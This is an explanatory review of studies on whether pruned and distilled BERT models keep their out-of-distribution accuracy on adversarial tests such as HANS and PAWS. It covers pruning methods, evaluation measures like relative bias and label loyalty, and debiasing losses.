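# Does a pruned language model keep its out-of-distribution generalisation?

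## Pruning, subnetworks and tests of generalisation

Pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network. Engineers prune to save memory and computation, and researchers also do it to find out which parts of a model do what. A language model can often lose a large share of its parts and still score almost as well as before on ordinary test data. These data come from the same source as the training data (they are *in-distribution*, or ID), and a model can do well on them by using shortcuts. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source, and researchers often build them so that a particular shortcut fails. Good ID scores therefore don't show whether a pruned model still does well on OOD data, and experiments on this have given conflicting results.

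### BERT and its parts

Many of these experiments use BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two steps. In pre-training, they blanked out some of the words in a 3.3-billion-word collection of books and English Wikipedia, and trained the model to restore them from the text on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, they added a small output layer for a particular task and kept training all the weights on labelled examples of that task, typically for three epochs (passes over the data). The *full model* is the fine-tuned model before pruning.

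BERT-base, the usual size, has 110 million parameters and 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, so there are 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks to prune. An attention head moves information between words by computing, for each word, how much to draw on every other word in the input. The feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. One feed-forward block holds about 4.7 million weights, as many as 24 heads.

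### Masks and sparsity

Let f(θ) be the model, where θ is the list of all its weights. A *mask* m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and the *subnetwork* is f(m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) describe a subnetwork as a copy of the model with some weights fixed to 0. If θ is (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2) and m is (1, 0, 1, 1), the second weight becomes 0 and the other three are unchanged. A whole attention head can be removed by multiplying its entire output by a single mask entry of 0.

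*Sparsity* is the share of prunable parts that the mask removes, here 25%. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different parts. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) counts individual weights, about 84 million in the layers of BERT-base. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) counts heads and feed-forward blocks, 156 in total. Removing all 12 feed-forward blocks would be 8% sparsity when counting heads and blocks, but about two thirds when counting weights.

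### Ways of choosing the mask

*Magnitude pruning* removes the individual weights with the smallest absolute values, usually over several rounds. In each round, Chen and colleagues trained BERT on a task, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their pre-trained values. At that rate, it takes 12 rounds to pass 70% sparsity. On MNLI, a task described below, their 70%-sparse subnetwork reached 82.6% after retraining, compared with 82.4% for the full model. A random mask of the same size reached 67.5%, so the choice of weights mattered.

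*Structured pruning* removes whole heads, feed-forward blocks or layers. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ and scored the head by how much changing ξ affects the model's loss L, measured as I = E|∂L/∂ξ|, the average size of the derivative over a set of examples. They removed the lowest-scoring heads and blocks step by step as long as the model kept 90% of its original score. Random masks did much better in structured pruning than in magnitude pruning. After retraining, random subnetworks of the same size mostly performed about as well as the chosen ones. A good score after structured pruning and retraining is therefore weak evidence that the surviving heads were better than the others, unless the study includes a random baseline.

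*Mask training* learns the mask by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each weight has a real-valued score m̂, and the mask is 1 where the score reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere. That step from score to mask has no usable gradient. The method gets round this by applying the gradient for the mask directly to the score,

m̂ ← m̂ − η ∂L/∂m,

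where η is the learning rate. Scores rise for weights whose presence lowers the loss. The same idea works for whole heads, so mask training and structured pruning can go together: one term is about how researchers find the mask, the other about what it removes. They also have to choose the loss. It can reward correct labels, or it can reward agreement with the full model's own predictions, mistakes included.

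Timing matters as well. When pruning happens during fine-tuning, or more training follows it, the surviving weights can adjust to make up for what has gone. With mask training after fine-tuning they cannot. If a subnetwork with frozen weights does well on OOD data, then the full model already contained what it needed, apart from whatever the mask itself contributes. If a retrained subnetwork does well, the retraining may have supplied the ability. (It is also possible to prune the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning.)

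### MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS

Most of the BERT studies use two tasks, each with an ordinary test set and an adversarial one. Some also use the fact-checking dataset FEVER and its "symmetric" test sets.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The task is to classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". MNLI includes a mild test of generalisation, a "mismatched" set from genres absent from the training data. Devlin and colleagues report that BERT-base scores 84.6% on familiar genres and 83.4% on new ones. A change of source does little harm by itself, but it does more when it breaks a shortcut the model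 relies on.

In MNLI the shortcut is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the answer is usually "entailment", so a model can learn that *heuristic*, a shallow rule that works on most of the training data, instead of learning to use syntax. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to detect this. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

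HANS covers three related heuristics, of which lexical overlap and constituent matter most for the pruning studies. The lexical-overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. Its trick cases swap subject and object, or rely on prepositional phrases, relative clauses, conjunctions or passives. The constituent heuristic accepts any complete clause or phrase of the premise, and fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept". Its trick cases put a clause under *if* or *unless*, under a verb such as *said*, beside such a conditional clause, in an *or* sentence, or after an adverb such as *probably*. (The remaining heuristic, subsequence, accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise.)

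The second task is paraphrase detection on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The model must decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. Pairs with the same words in a different order are rare in QQP, and about 80% of them are paraphrases, so word overlap again works as a shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the PAWS dataset to counter this shortcut, mainly by swapping words and having people check the results. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Their BERT model scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS.

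### What counts as chance

BERT's 33.5% on PAWS is below the 50% that random guessing gets. Only 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that takes the shortcut of calling every pair a paraphrase scores about 31%, close to BERT's score, and one that calls none a paraphrase scores about 69%. Studies that keep only the non-paraphrases, as Bhaskar and colleagues do, lower the shortcut's score to 0% and leave random guessing at 50%. Random guessing also gets 50% on QQP, but always answering "different" gets 63%, the share of negative pairs given in *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that includes QQP. MNLI has three balanced labels, so random guessing gets about 33%.

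HANS scores need more care to interpret, because two models that behave very differently can both score 50% overall. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and researchers count a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment. The heuristic gives the right answer, entailment, on half of the 30,000 examples. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 100% on that half, 0% on the other and 50% overall. As Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI*, a model that picks among the three MNLI labels at random leans towards non-entailment. It would score about 33% on the first half and 67% on the second, which is again 50% overall.

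Real models show the same problem. Across a hundred fine-tuned BERTs in the experiment described next, accuracy averaged about 98% on the half of HANS where the heuristics give the right answer and about 15% on the other half, the non-entailment cases. The overall accuracy of 57% hides this gap, so the scores on the non-entailment subcases are more useful for judging the effects of pruning.

### Two findings about unpruned BERT

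Even without pruning, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and in the order of the training examples. On MNLI all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS they spread widely on several of the non-entailment subcases, though on passives every run failed almost completely:

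| Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
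| Clause under *if* or *unless* | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 2% | 42% | 17% |

The standard deviation across runs on subject-object swap was 17 points. If a pruned model scores 17 points below a full model from another run, the gap may come from chance differences between the runs, so a fair comparison tests the pruned model against the full model it came from and repeats this over several runs. Pruning adds further variation, since subnetworks of a single fine-tuned model can differ in much the same way. The differences between runs also seem to be more than noise in the scores. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues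 found in 2022 that the runs that generalise and the runs that follow the heuristic lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

The other finding is that longer fine-tuning can improve out-of-distribution accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off around epoch 3, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about epoch 10. They trace the later gains to a few training examples that contradict the shortcut of predicting entailment or paraphrase from word overlap. MNLI's training set of 393,000 pairs has 727 non-entailment examples in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words. The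 model takes much longer to fit these examples than the rest. When Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap non-entailment pairs from the training data, HANS accuracy fell towards chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

A full model fine-tuned for three epochs may have little OOD ability to lose when it is pruned. Bhargava and colleagues found published HANS scores for plain BERT-base ranging from 50.0% to 62.5%, and got 54% and 69% themselves using two training programs that gave nearly the same MNLI scores. They also fine-tuned smaller BERTs, including one with 41.7 million parameters that reached 80% on MNLI but only 52% on HANS. That model was small from the start rather than pruned, but its scores hint that OOD ability needs more capacity than ID accuracy does.

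HANS and PAWS are also only two tests, and success on one OOD test does not guarantee success on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, on several OOD sets throughout fine-tuning. After controlling for ID accuracy, they found no general tendency for scores on different sets to rise and fall together. Scores on two sets could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another.

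### How a small loss hides a large one

A hypothetical example shows how ID accuracy can hide the damage from pruning. Suppose a heuristic gives the wrong answer on 40 of the 1,000 cases in an ID test set. The full model gets 32 of those 40 right (80%), the pruned model gets 8 right (20%), and their results on the other 960 cases are the same. ID accuracy drops by 24 cases in 1,000, or 2.4 points. Accuracy would drop by 60 points on a test made only of cases where the heuristic fails, and by 30 points on a test like HANS, where it fails on half the cases.

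Researchers often call a subnetwork *faithful* when it behaves like the full model on a stated dataset, within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the invented subnetwork is faithful on the ID data but far from faithful on the hard cases. The *generalisation gap* is how much more a pruned model falls short of the full model, or differs from it, on OOD data than on ID data.

If anything, 4% is too high. Tu and colleagues counted 727 clear counterexamples in MNLI's training set, about 0.2% of the total. If the test data contain them at the same rate, a pruned model that failed every one would lose at most 0.2 points of ID accuracy, much less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of the hundred unpruned runs.

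## Magnitude and head pruning during fine-tuning in BERT

The first warnings about pruning came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several sparsities, removing the smallest weights during training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.0% at 70% sparsity, but accuracy on 372 of the classes shifted significantly relative to the overall score. At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks on about a tenth of the test images. Most of these images were already difficult. An unpruned network classified only 40% of them correctly, and volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of a sample, compared with 9% for other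 images.

Pruning hurt performance more on altered photographs than on clean ones. At 90% sparsity, the networks lost 4 points on clean images and 17 points (from 42% to 25%) on images with one kind of speckled noise.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy dropped by more than half a percentage point. They retrained after every round of pruning. For one small classifier, they could remove 85% of the weights when testing on ordinary images but only 67% on corrupted ones, and close to none for some types of noise. For another network, the figures were 98% and 96%. Adding some corruptions to the training images recovered much of what had been lost, and they suspect this worked partly because the corruptions held back for testing resembled the ones in training. *A Winning Hand* (2021), however, reports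 that lottery-ticket-style pruning can improve accuracy on corrupted images if the network is large enough to start with.

### Weights removed, MNLI kept, HANS lost

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (first posted in 2021, published in 2023), tested whether BERT-base keeps its out-of-distribution generalisation when pruned. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on each of three tasks and removed the smallest weights as they did so. They did not reset the remaining weights, which could adjust to the removals. They trained only on in-distribution examples with their correct labels. They averaged each result over three runs and compared it with the full model, but did not test random masks.

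They pruned only the 12 layers and left the word embeddings alone. But they calculated the parameter counts they list, such as 43.6 million at 60% sparsity, from all 109 million parameters, embeddings included, so it is not quite clear how many weights remained. Above 70% sparsity, training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply even on in-distribution data.

The table gives the paper's MNLI and HANS accuracies and its summary measure, relative bias, which the next part explains. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show how much of the full model's lead over random guessing (33.3% on MNLI, 50% on HANS) pruning removed.

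| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias | Lead over chance lost, MNLI | Lead over chance lost, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full model) | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 | – | – |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 1.182 | none | 44% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.204 | 0.4% | 52% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 1.266 | 1.6% | 71% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 1.249 | 4.7% | 78% |

At 60% sparsity, the pruned model scores 0.8 points lower than the full model on MNLI and 7.0 points lower on HANS. The full model was only 9.8 points above chance on HANS, so pruning removed most of that margin.

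Du and colleagues don't report how much their HANS scores vary between runs. McCoy and colleagues' standard deviations for the six HANS categories, taken across a hundred unpruned BERTs, imply that the overall score varies by 2 to 3 points from run to run. Two averages of three runs can easily differ by 2 points by chance, so the 4.3-point loss at 20% sparsity is suggestive, while the 7.0-point loss at 60% is hard to attribute to chance. All the comparisons also share one baseline, the full model's average of 59.8%. If that average was 2 points too high, every HANS loss in the study is 2 points too large, but this would not explain why the scores keep falling as sparsity rises.

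### Relative bias and the floor

Du and colleagues wanted a single number for how much more a compressed model loses on OOD data than on ID data. They start with the relative drop from ID accuracy to OOD accuracy,

Δ = (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy) / ID accuracy,

and divide the compressed model's Δ by the full model's. A result above 1 means that the compressed model has the larger relative drop. For 60% sparsity on MNLI the calculation is

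- full model: (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290
- pruned model: (83.4 − 52.8) / 83.4 = 0.367
- relative bias: 0.367 / 0.290 = 1.266.

At 70% sparsity, relative bias improves to 1.249, although the model is worse on both tests. HANS accuracy, already close to the 50% expected from guessing, dropped by only 0.6 points, from 52.8% to 52.2%, while MNLI accuracy dropped by 1.6 points, so the gap between the two scores shrank. A model that guesses at random on both tests has Δ = (33.3 − 50) / 33.3 = −0.5 and a relative bias of −1.7, which makes it far less biased than BERT by this measure.

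The measure is therefore misleading whenever OOD accuracy is near its floor, as it nearly always is in this study. The lead over chance doesn't have this problem and keeps shrinking as sparsity increases. But it starts at only 9.8 points, so each point of noise in the HANS score changes the percentage of the lead lost by about 10 points.

### Removing 28 heads

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues removed whole attention heads during fine-tuning. They ranked the heads by Prasanna and colleagues' importance score, which is an average over examples, and removed the 28 lowest-scoring heads out of 144. Removing more did significant harm on the ID data. They made three pruned versions of this size:

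| Heads kept | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 |
| 116, version 1 | 84.1% | 55.5% | 1.172 |
| 116, version 2 | 84.2% | 53.7% | 1.250 |
| 116, version 3 | 84.0% | 55.3% | 1.176 |

MNLI accuracy is practically unchanged, but HANS accuracy is 4.3 to 6.1 points lower, about the same drop as magnitude pruning caused at 20 to 40% sparsity. The 28 heads contain only about 5.5 million weights, roughly 6% of those in BERT's layers. Removing heads therefore lowered HANS accuracy more per weight than magnitude pruning did, even though these heads mattered least for the training loss. A head that matters only for rare counterexamples to the heuristic would score low on this measure, because such examples contribute little to the average. A comparison with 28 randomly chosen heads would be needed to tell whether the ranking caused the drop or whether removing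 any 28 heads would have had the same effect.

### Smaller losses on FEVER and QQP

In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can often choose the right label without the evidence. Their BERT classifier got 61.7% right from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. The people who wrote false claims tended to use negations, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" carry the label "refutes".

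They built a symmetric test set to remove this shortcut. They took a claim with its evidence, such as "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and a sentence saying that he joined Plato's Academy there, and wrote a contrary claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", with invented evidence that supports it. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four examples, two supported and two refuted. Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that looks only at claims gets exactly 50%. An ordinary BERT that reads both claim and evidence scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted cases in FEVER and 58.3% on the new pairs.

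Du and colleagues used two versions of this set, with 712 examples each. For QQP they used the Quora part of PAWS (677 examples) and a part drawn from Wikipedia (8,000 examples).

| Test set | Full model | 20% sparsity | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (ID) | 86.2% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Symmetric, version 1 | 58.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 56.6% |
| Symmetric, version 2 | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
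| QQP (ID) | 90.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| PAWS, Wikipedia | 48.9% | 47.2% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| PAWS, Quora | 34.7% | 33.5% | 32.4% | 31.8% | 30.7% |

The losses go in the same direction as on HANS but are much smaller. At 60% sparsity, relative bias is 1.068 on FEVER and 1.061 on QQP.

The losses on the symmetric sets are small enough to be noise. A loss of 2 points on 712 examples is 14 examples, and in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) BERT-base scores 55.1% on the symmetric test with a spread of 1.5 points between runs. The Wikipedia part of PAWS is better evidence because it is much larger, and accuracy on it falls at every step, by 3.5 points in all. On the Quora part, the unpruned model scored less than 4 points above the 31% that the shortcut gets, so accuracy again had little room to fall.

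The HANS result is therefore the main evidence for the study's conclusion that pruned models are less robust. A year later, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after finding BERT subnetworks that keep or improve on the full model's OOD accuracy.

### Which examples suffer

Du and colleagues explain the losses by saying that pruned models overfit to the examples a shortcut solves. To test this they went back to MNLI's ordinary development set and split it into easy and hard examples. The split comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which describes a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. The 5,488 examples that the classifier gets right are "easy" and the 4,302 it gets wrong are "hard". (This is a different shortcut from the word overlap that HANS tests.)

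At 40% sparsity the pruned model got 91.0% of the easy examples right and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity the gap was 22.7 points, but the model had also lost a good deal of its overall accuracy. Some of the damage is therefore visible on the hard examples in ID data, much as in the image study by Hooker and colleagues.

The gap may instead widen simply because the full model only just gets the hard examples right, so any disturbance tends to change its answers to those first. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in much larger models after quantisation (storing weights at lower precision). Answers changed mostly where the model's top two options had nearly equal probabilities. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision model, the changed decisions also fall disproportionately on items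 where the original model had low confidence.

Separate scores for the two halves of HANS would help decide between the explanations. A pruned model that relies more on the heuristic should lose accuracy only on the non-entailment half, while one that has merely become noisier should lose some on both. Du and colleagues report only the overall score. If their models kept about 98% accuracy on the entailment half, as the unpruned BERTs of McCoy and colleagues did, then accuracy on the non-entailment half fell from about 22% to about 8% at 60% sparsity. That drop would fit the shortcut explanation well, but it depends on the assumed 98%.

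### Distilled models and their controls

Knowledge distillation is another way to get a smaller model. Researchers train a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs or internal states of a large one (the teacher). Du and colleagues fine-tuned two distilled versions of BERT-base, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on the same tasks. Each has 66 million parameters.

A distilled model could do badly on OOD data because of the distillation or just because it is small. They therefore added two models of the same size made without distillation. One consists of the first six layers of BERT-base, and the other is a six-layer BERT pre-trained from scratch.

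| Model | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric, version 1 | PAWS, Wikipedia | Relative bias, average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 48.9% | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 51.9% | 48.1% | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 46.8% | 1.162 |
| First six layers only | 80.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.0% | 1.155 |
| Six layers, own pre-training | 81.6% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 46.4% | 1.130 |

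Du and colleagues conclude that low capacity is only part of the explanation and that compression itself contributes significantly. They note that the undistilled models have lower relative bias, and that the three versions with 116 heads score differently on HANS despite their equal size.

The figures support this only weakly. All four small models score within 2.2 points of chance on HANS and within 1 point of one another. MiniLM has higher relative bias than the truncated BERT mainly because it does better on MNLI, which raises the measure even though the two are almost level on HANS. DistilBERT is the best of the four on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. The clearer pattern is that every six-layer model, distilled or not, lost at least three quarters of BERT-base's lead over chance on HANS. That fits the low HANS score of the small, never-pruned BERT that Bhargava and colleagues trained.

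Magnitude pruning did somewhat better at a comparable size. Du and colleagues count 65.4 million parameters in BERT-base after 40% of its weights are removed, and this pruned model gets 54.7% on HANS. It keeps all 12 layers, which may matter more than the number of weights.

### A remedy based on difficulty

If pruned models learn the easy examples too well, making them less confident about those examples might help. Training examples don't come labelled as easy or hard, so Du and colleagues first estimate difficulty and then use the estimate in training. Their method has four steps.

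1. Prune BERT-base to five sparsities between 20% and 85%. For each training example, compute the loss under all five models and take the variance v of the five values. An easy example has a similar loss at every sparsity. The loss on a hard one changes as weights disappear. On MNLI's development set, sorting examples by this variance agreed with the easy/hard split above in 82.8% of cases.

2. Rescale the variance to a difficulty d between a minimum α and 1:

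   d = α + (1 − α)(v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min).

The hardest example gets d = 1 and the easiest gets d = α. They set α to 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP based on the model's performance on easy and hard ID examples, without using the OOD sets.

3. Fine-tune the full BERT-base as a teacher, and smooth its predicted probabilities p for each example by raising them to the power d and rescaling them to sum to 1:

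   s_j = p_j^d / Σ_k p_k^d.

   With d = 1 nothing changes. With d = 0.5, a confident prediction of (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) becomes about (0.78, 0.14, 0.08).

4. Prune and fine-tune the model as before, but with a loss that gives a weight of 0.1 to the correct labels and 0.9 to agreement with the smoothed predictions.

The pruned model still learns the right answer to easy examples, but it no longer gains anything from being almost certain about them. Du and colleagues compared the method with five others at 40% sparsity:

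| Training method at 40% sparsity | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric, version 1 | PAWS, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.0% | 54.7% | 57.2% | 46.6% |
| Teacher's predictions, unsmoothed | 84.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 47.3% |
| Same smoothing for every example | 84.2% | 56.5% | 60.7% | 47.2% |
| Less weight on easy examples (focal loss) | 84.0% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 46.2% |
| More weight on examples an earlier model got wrong | 83.8% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 47.3% |
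| Smoothing by difficulty | 84.2% | 58.6% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| *Full model, ordinary fine-tuning* | 84.2% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 48.9% |

HANS accuracy rises from 54.7% to 58.6%, recovering about three quarters of the loss from pruning without lowering MNLI accuracy. The gap between easy and hard examples narrows from 16.1 to 14.4 points, partly because the model does slightly worse on the easy ones (90.3%, down from 91.0%). MiniLM gains more on HANS, from 51.4% to 57.8%.

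It is less clear whether the method repairs damage from pruning in particular. The remedied model beats the full model by 3 points on the symmetric FEVER set, so the training must do more than restore what pruning removed. Du and colleagues did not train an unpruned BERT-base on the smoothed predictions. If that model also improved by 4 points on HANS, the gap between the pruned and full models would be as wide as before.

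Still, the weights left at 40% sparsity are evidently enough for a HANS score close to the full model's. Ordinary fine-tuning did not provide the training signal needed to reach that score. Liebenwein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their image networks, which regained much of their robustness when trained on more varied data.

### Does the pruned model give the same answers?

A pruned model can have the same accuracy as the full model but be right on different examples. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that if two models both have accuracy a, the share of examples that both get right can be anything from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to a. For example, two models with 84% accuracy on MNLI could both be right on as few as 68% of the examples.

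Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, proposed measuring agreement directly. *Label loyalty* is the percentage of inputs on which the compressed model gives the same label as the original, whether or not the label is correct. *Probability loyalty* also takes confidence into account. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two models assign to the labels, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

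probability loyalty = 1 − √D, where D = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Probability loyalty is 1 when the two models give identical probabilities, and lower when they predict the same label with different confidence.

They removed 45% of the heads from a BERT-base that they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, and then tried two kinds of further training:

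| Model | MNLI | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% of heads removed | 80.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned again on the labels | 83.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| The same, trained on the original's predictions | 84.2% | 93.3% | 93.0% |

Further training on the labels recovered most of the accuracy but hardly any of the agreement with the original model. Training on the original's predictions recovered both, as expected, since the loss rewards agreement. Even so, a model only 0.3 points less accurate than the original gave a different label on one example in 15.

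McCoy and colleagues found that pairs of the hundred unpruned BERTs agreed on 93.1% of MNLI's development examples on average. The best of the pruned models agrees with its original about as often as a separate fine-tuning run would, and the other two agree less often. Those hundred runs also had very different scores on parts of HANS, so a label loyalty of 93% on MNLI does not ensure that two models will behave alike on OOD data. Xu and colleagues measured label loyalty on MNLI's ordinary test set. For OOD behaviour they used an automatic attack that replaces words until the model changes its answer, and there the head-pruned model did marginally better than the original (9.1% accuracy after the attack, against 8.1%). Robustness to this kind of attack evidently need not fall when HANS accuracy does.

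Later studies have found the same disagreement in much larger models. Dutta and colleagues count "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As they removed more layers from a 13-billion-parameter model, flips increased almost linearly while accuracy on a standard exam-style benchmark barely changed. Wrong answers tend to be less certain and so change more often, which is how answers that become right can offset those that become wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the uncompressed one. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had flipped.

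Agreement is also a limited measure because it counts all changed answers equally, regardless of their consequences. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared two pruned versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differed from the original on nearly the same share of next-word choices. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the version pruned with Wanda, which also uses the size of each weight's inputs, gained 4.8 points.

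## Sparse BERT subnetworks that keep or improve out-of-distribution accuracy

Du and colleagues found that pruned BERTs lose most of the full model's margin on HANS. On the same three tasks, however, Liu and colleagues (2022) found subnetworks with only 30% of BERT-base's weights that score nearly as well as the full model on in-distribution data and better on out-of-distribution data. The size of the improvement depends on the loss used to choose the mask and on which full model serves as the baseline.

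### Three ways to combine pruning and fine-tuning

The experiments cover three settings:

- **Fine-tune, then prune.** The mask applies to a BERT that has already learned the task.
- **Prune, then fine-tune.** After choosing a mask, they reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune that subnetwork by itself, much as Chen and colleagues did in their lottery-ticket experiments.
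- **Prune without fine-tuning.** They learn a mask directly on pre-trained BERT, so its weights never change for the task.

The experiments use both magnitude pruning, which keeps training the surviving weights between removals, and mask training, which keeps the weights frozen. Mask training applies the mask's gradient directly to the scores that determine the mask, a method called the *straight-through estimator*.

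Mask training starts from the mask that magnitude pruning would choose. In each weight matrix, the smallest weights start with a score of 0, all others start with 0.02, and the threshold starts at 0.01. A removed weight can come back because its score still receives gradients. Liu and colleagues adjust the threshold at regular intervals to keep every matrix at the target sparsity.

### A loss that discounts the shortcut

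The masks are trained with two losses. Ordinary cross-entropy is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability. A debiasing loss called *product of experts* gives little weight to examples that a shortcut already solves.

It needs a second, very simple model that can use only the shortcut. Let p_b be this bias model's probabilities for the labels and p_m the main model's. The method multiplies them label by label and rescales the result to sum to 1:

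q_j = p_m,j · p_b,j / Σ_k p_m,k · p_b,k.

The loss is −log q_y, where y is the correct label. Suppose an MNLI hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and the bias model gives "entailment" 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If the main model is undecided, with a third on each label, the losses are:

| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (shortcut right) | 1.10 | 0.11 |
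| Contradiction (shortcut wrong) | 1.10 | 3.00 |

When the shortcut is right, the combined prediction is already good, so changing the main model improves it little. When the shortcut is wrong, the main model must favour "contradiction" over "entailment" by 18 to 1 just to make the two equally likely in the combined prediction. Training therefore concentrates on the rare counterexamples. The bias model is not used at test time.

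This training requires knowing the shortcut in advance, though. For MNLI and QQP, the bias model is a linear classifier with five inputs. One is whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and another is whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. These match two of the three heuristics that HANS tests, so the loss encodes part of what HANS tests even though the training uses no HANS examples.

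### Pruning a fine-tuned BERT

Liu and colleagues average over four runs and plot most of their results. The paper refers readers to the code repository for exact values, but the repository's description, *sparse and robust PLM*, still listed them as a task to be done in a copy from 2024. The main findings for BERT-base are therefore mostly qualitative:

- Up to 70% sparsity, all four combinations of pruning method and loss keep at least 95% of the full model's ID score. For a model with 84% on MNLI, that allows a loss of about 4 points.
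- With the ordinary loss, scores on HANS and PAWS are slightly higher than the full model's.
- With product of experts, OOD scores are higher still and ID scores slightly lower.
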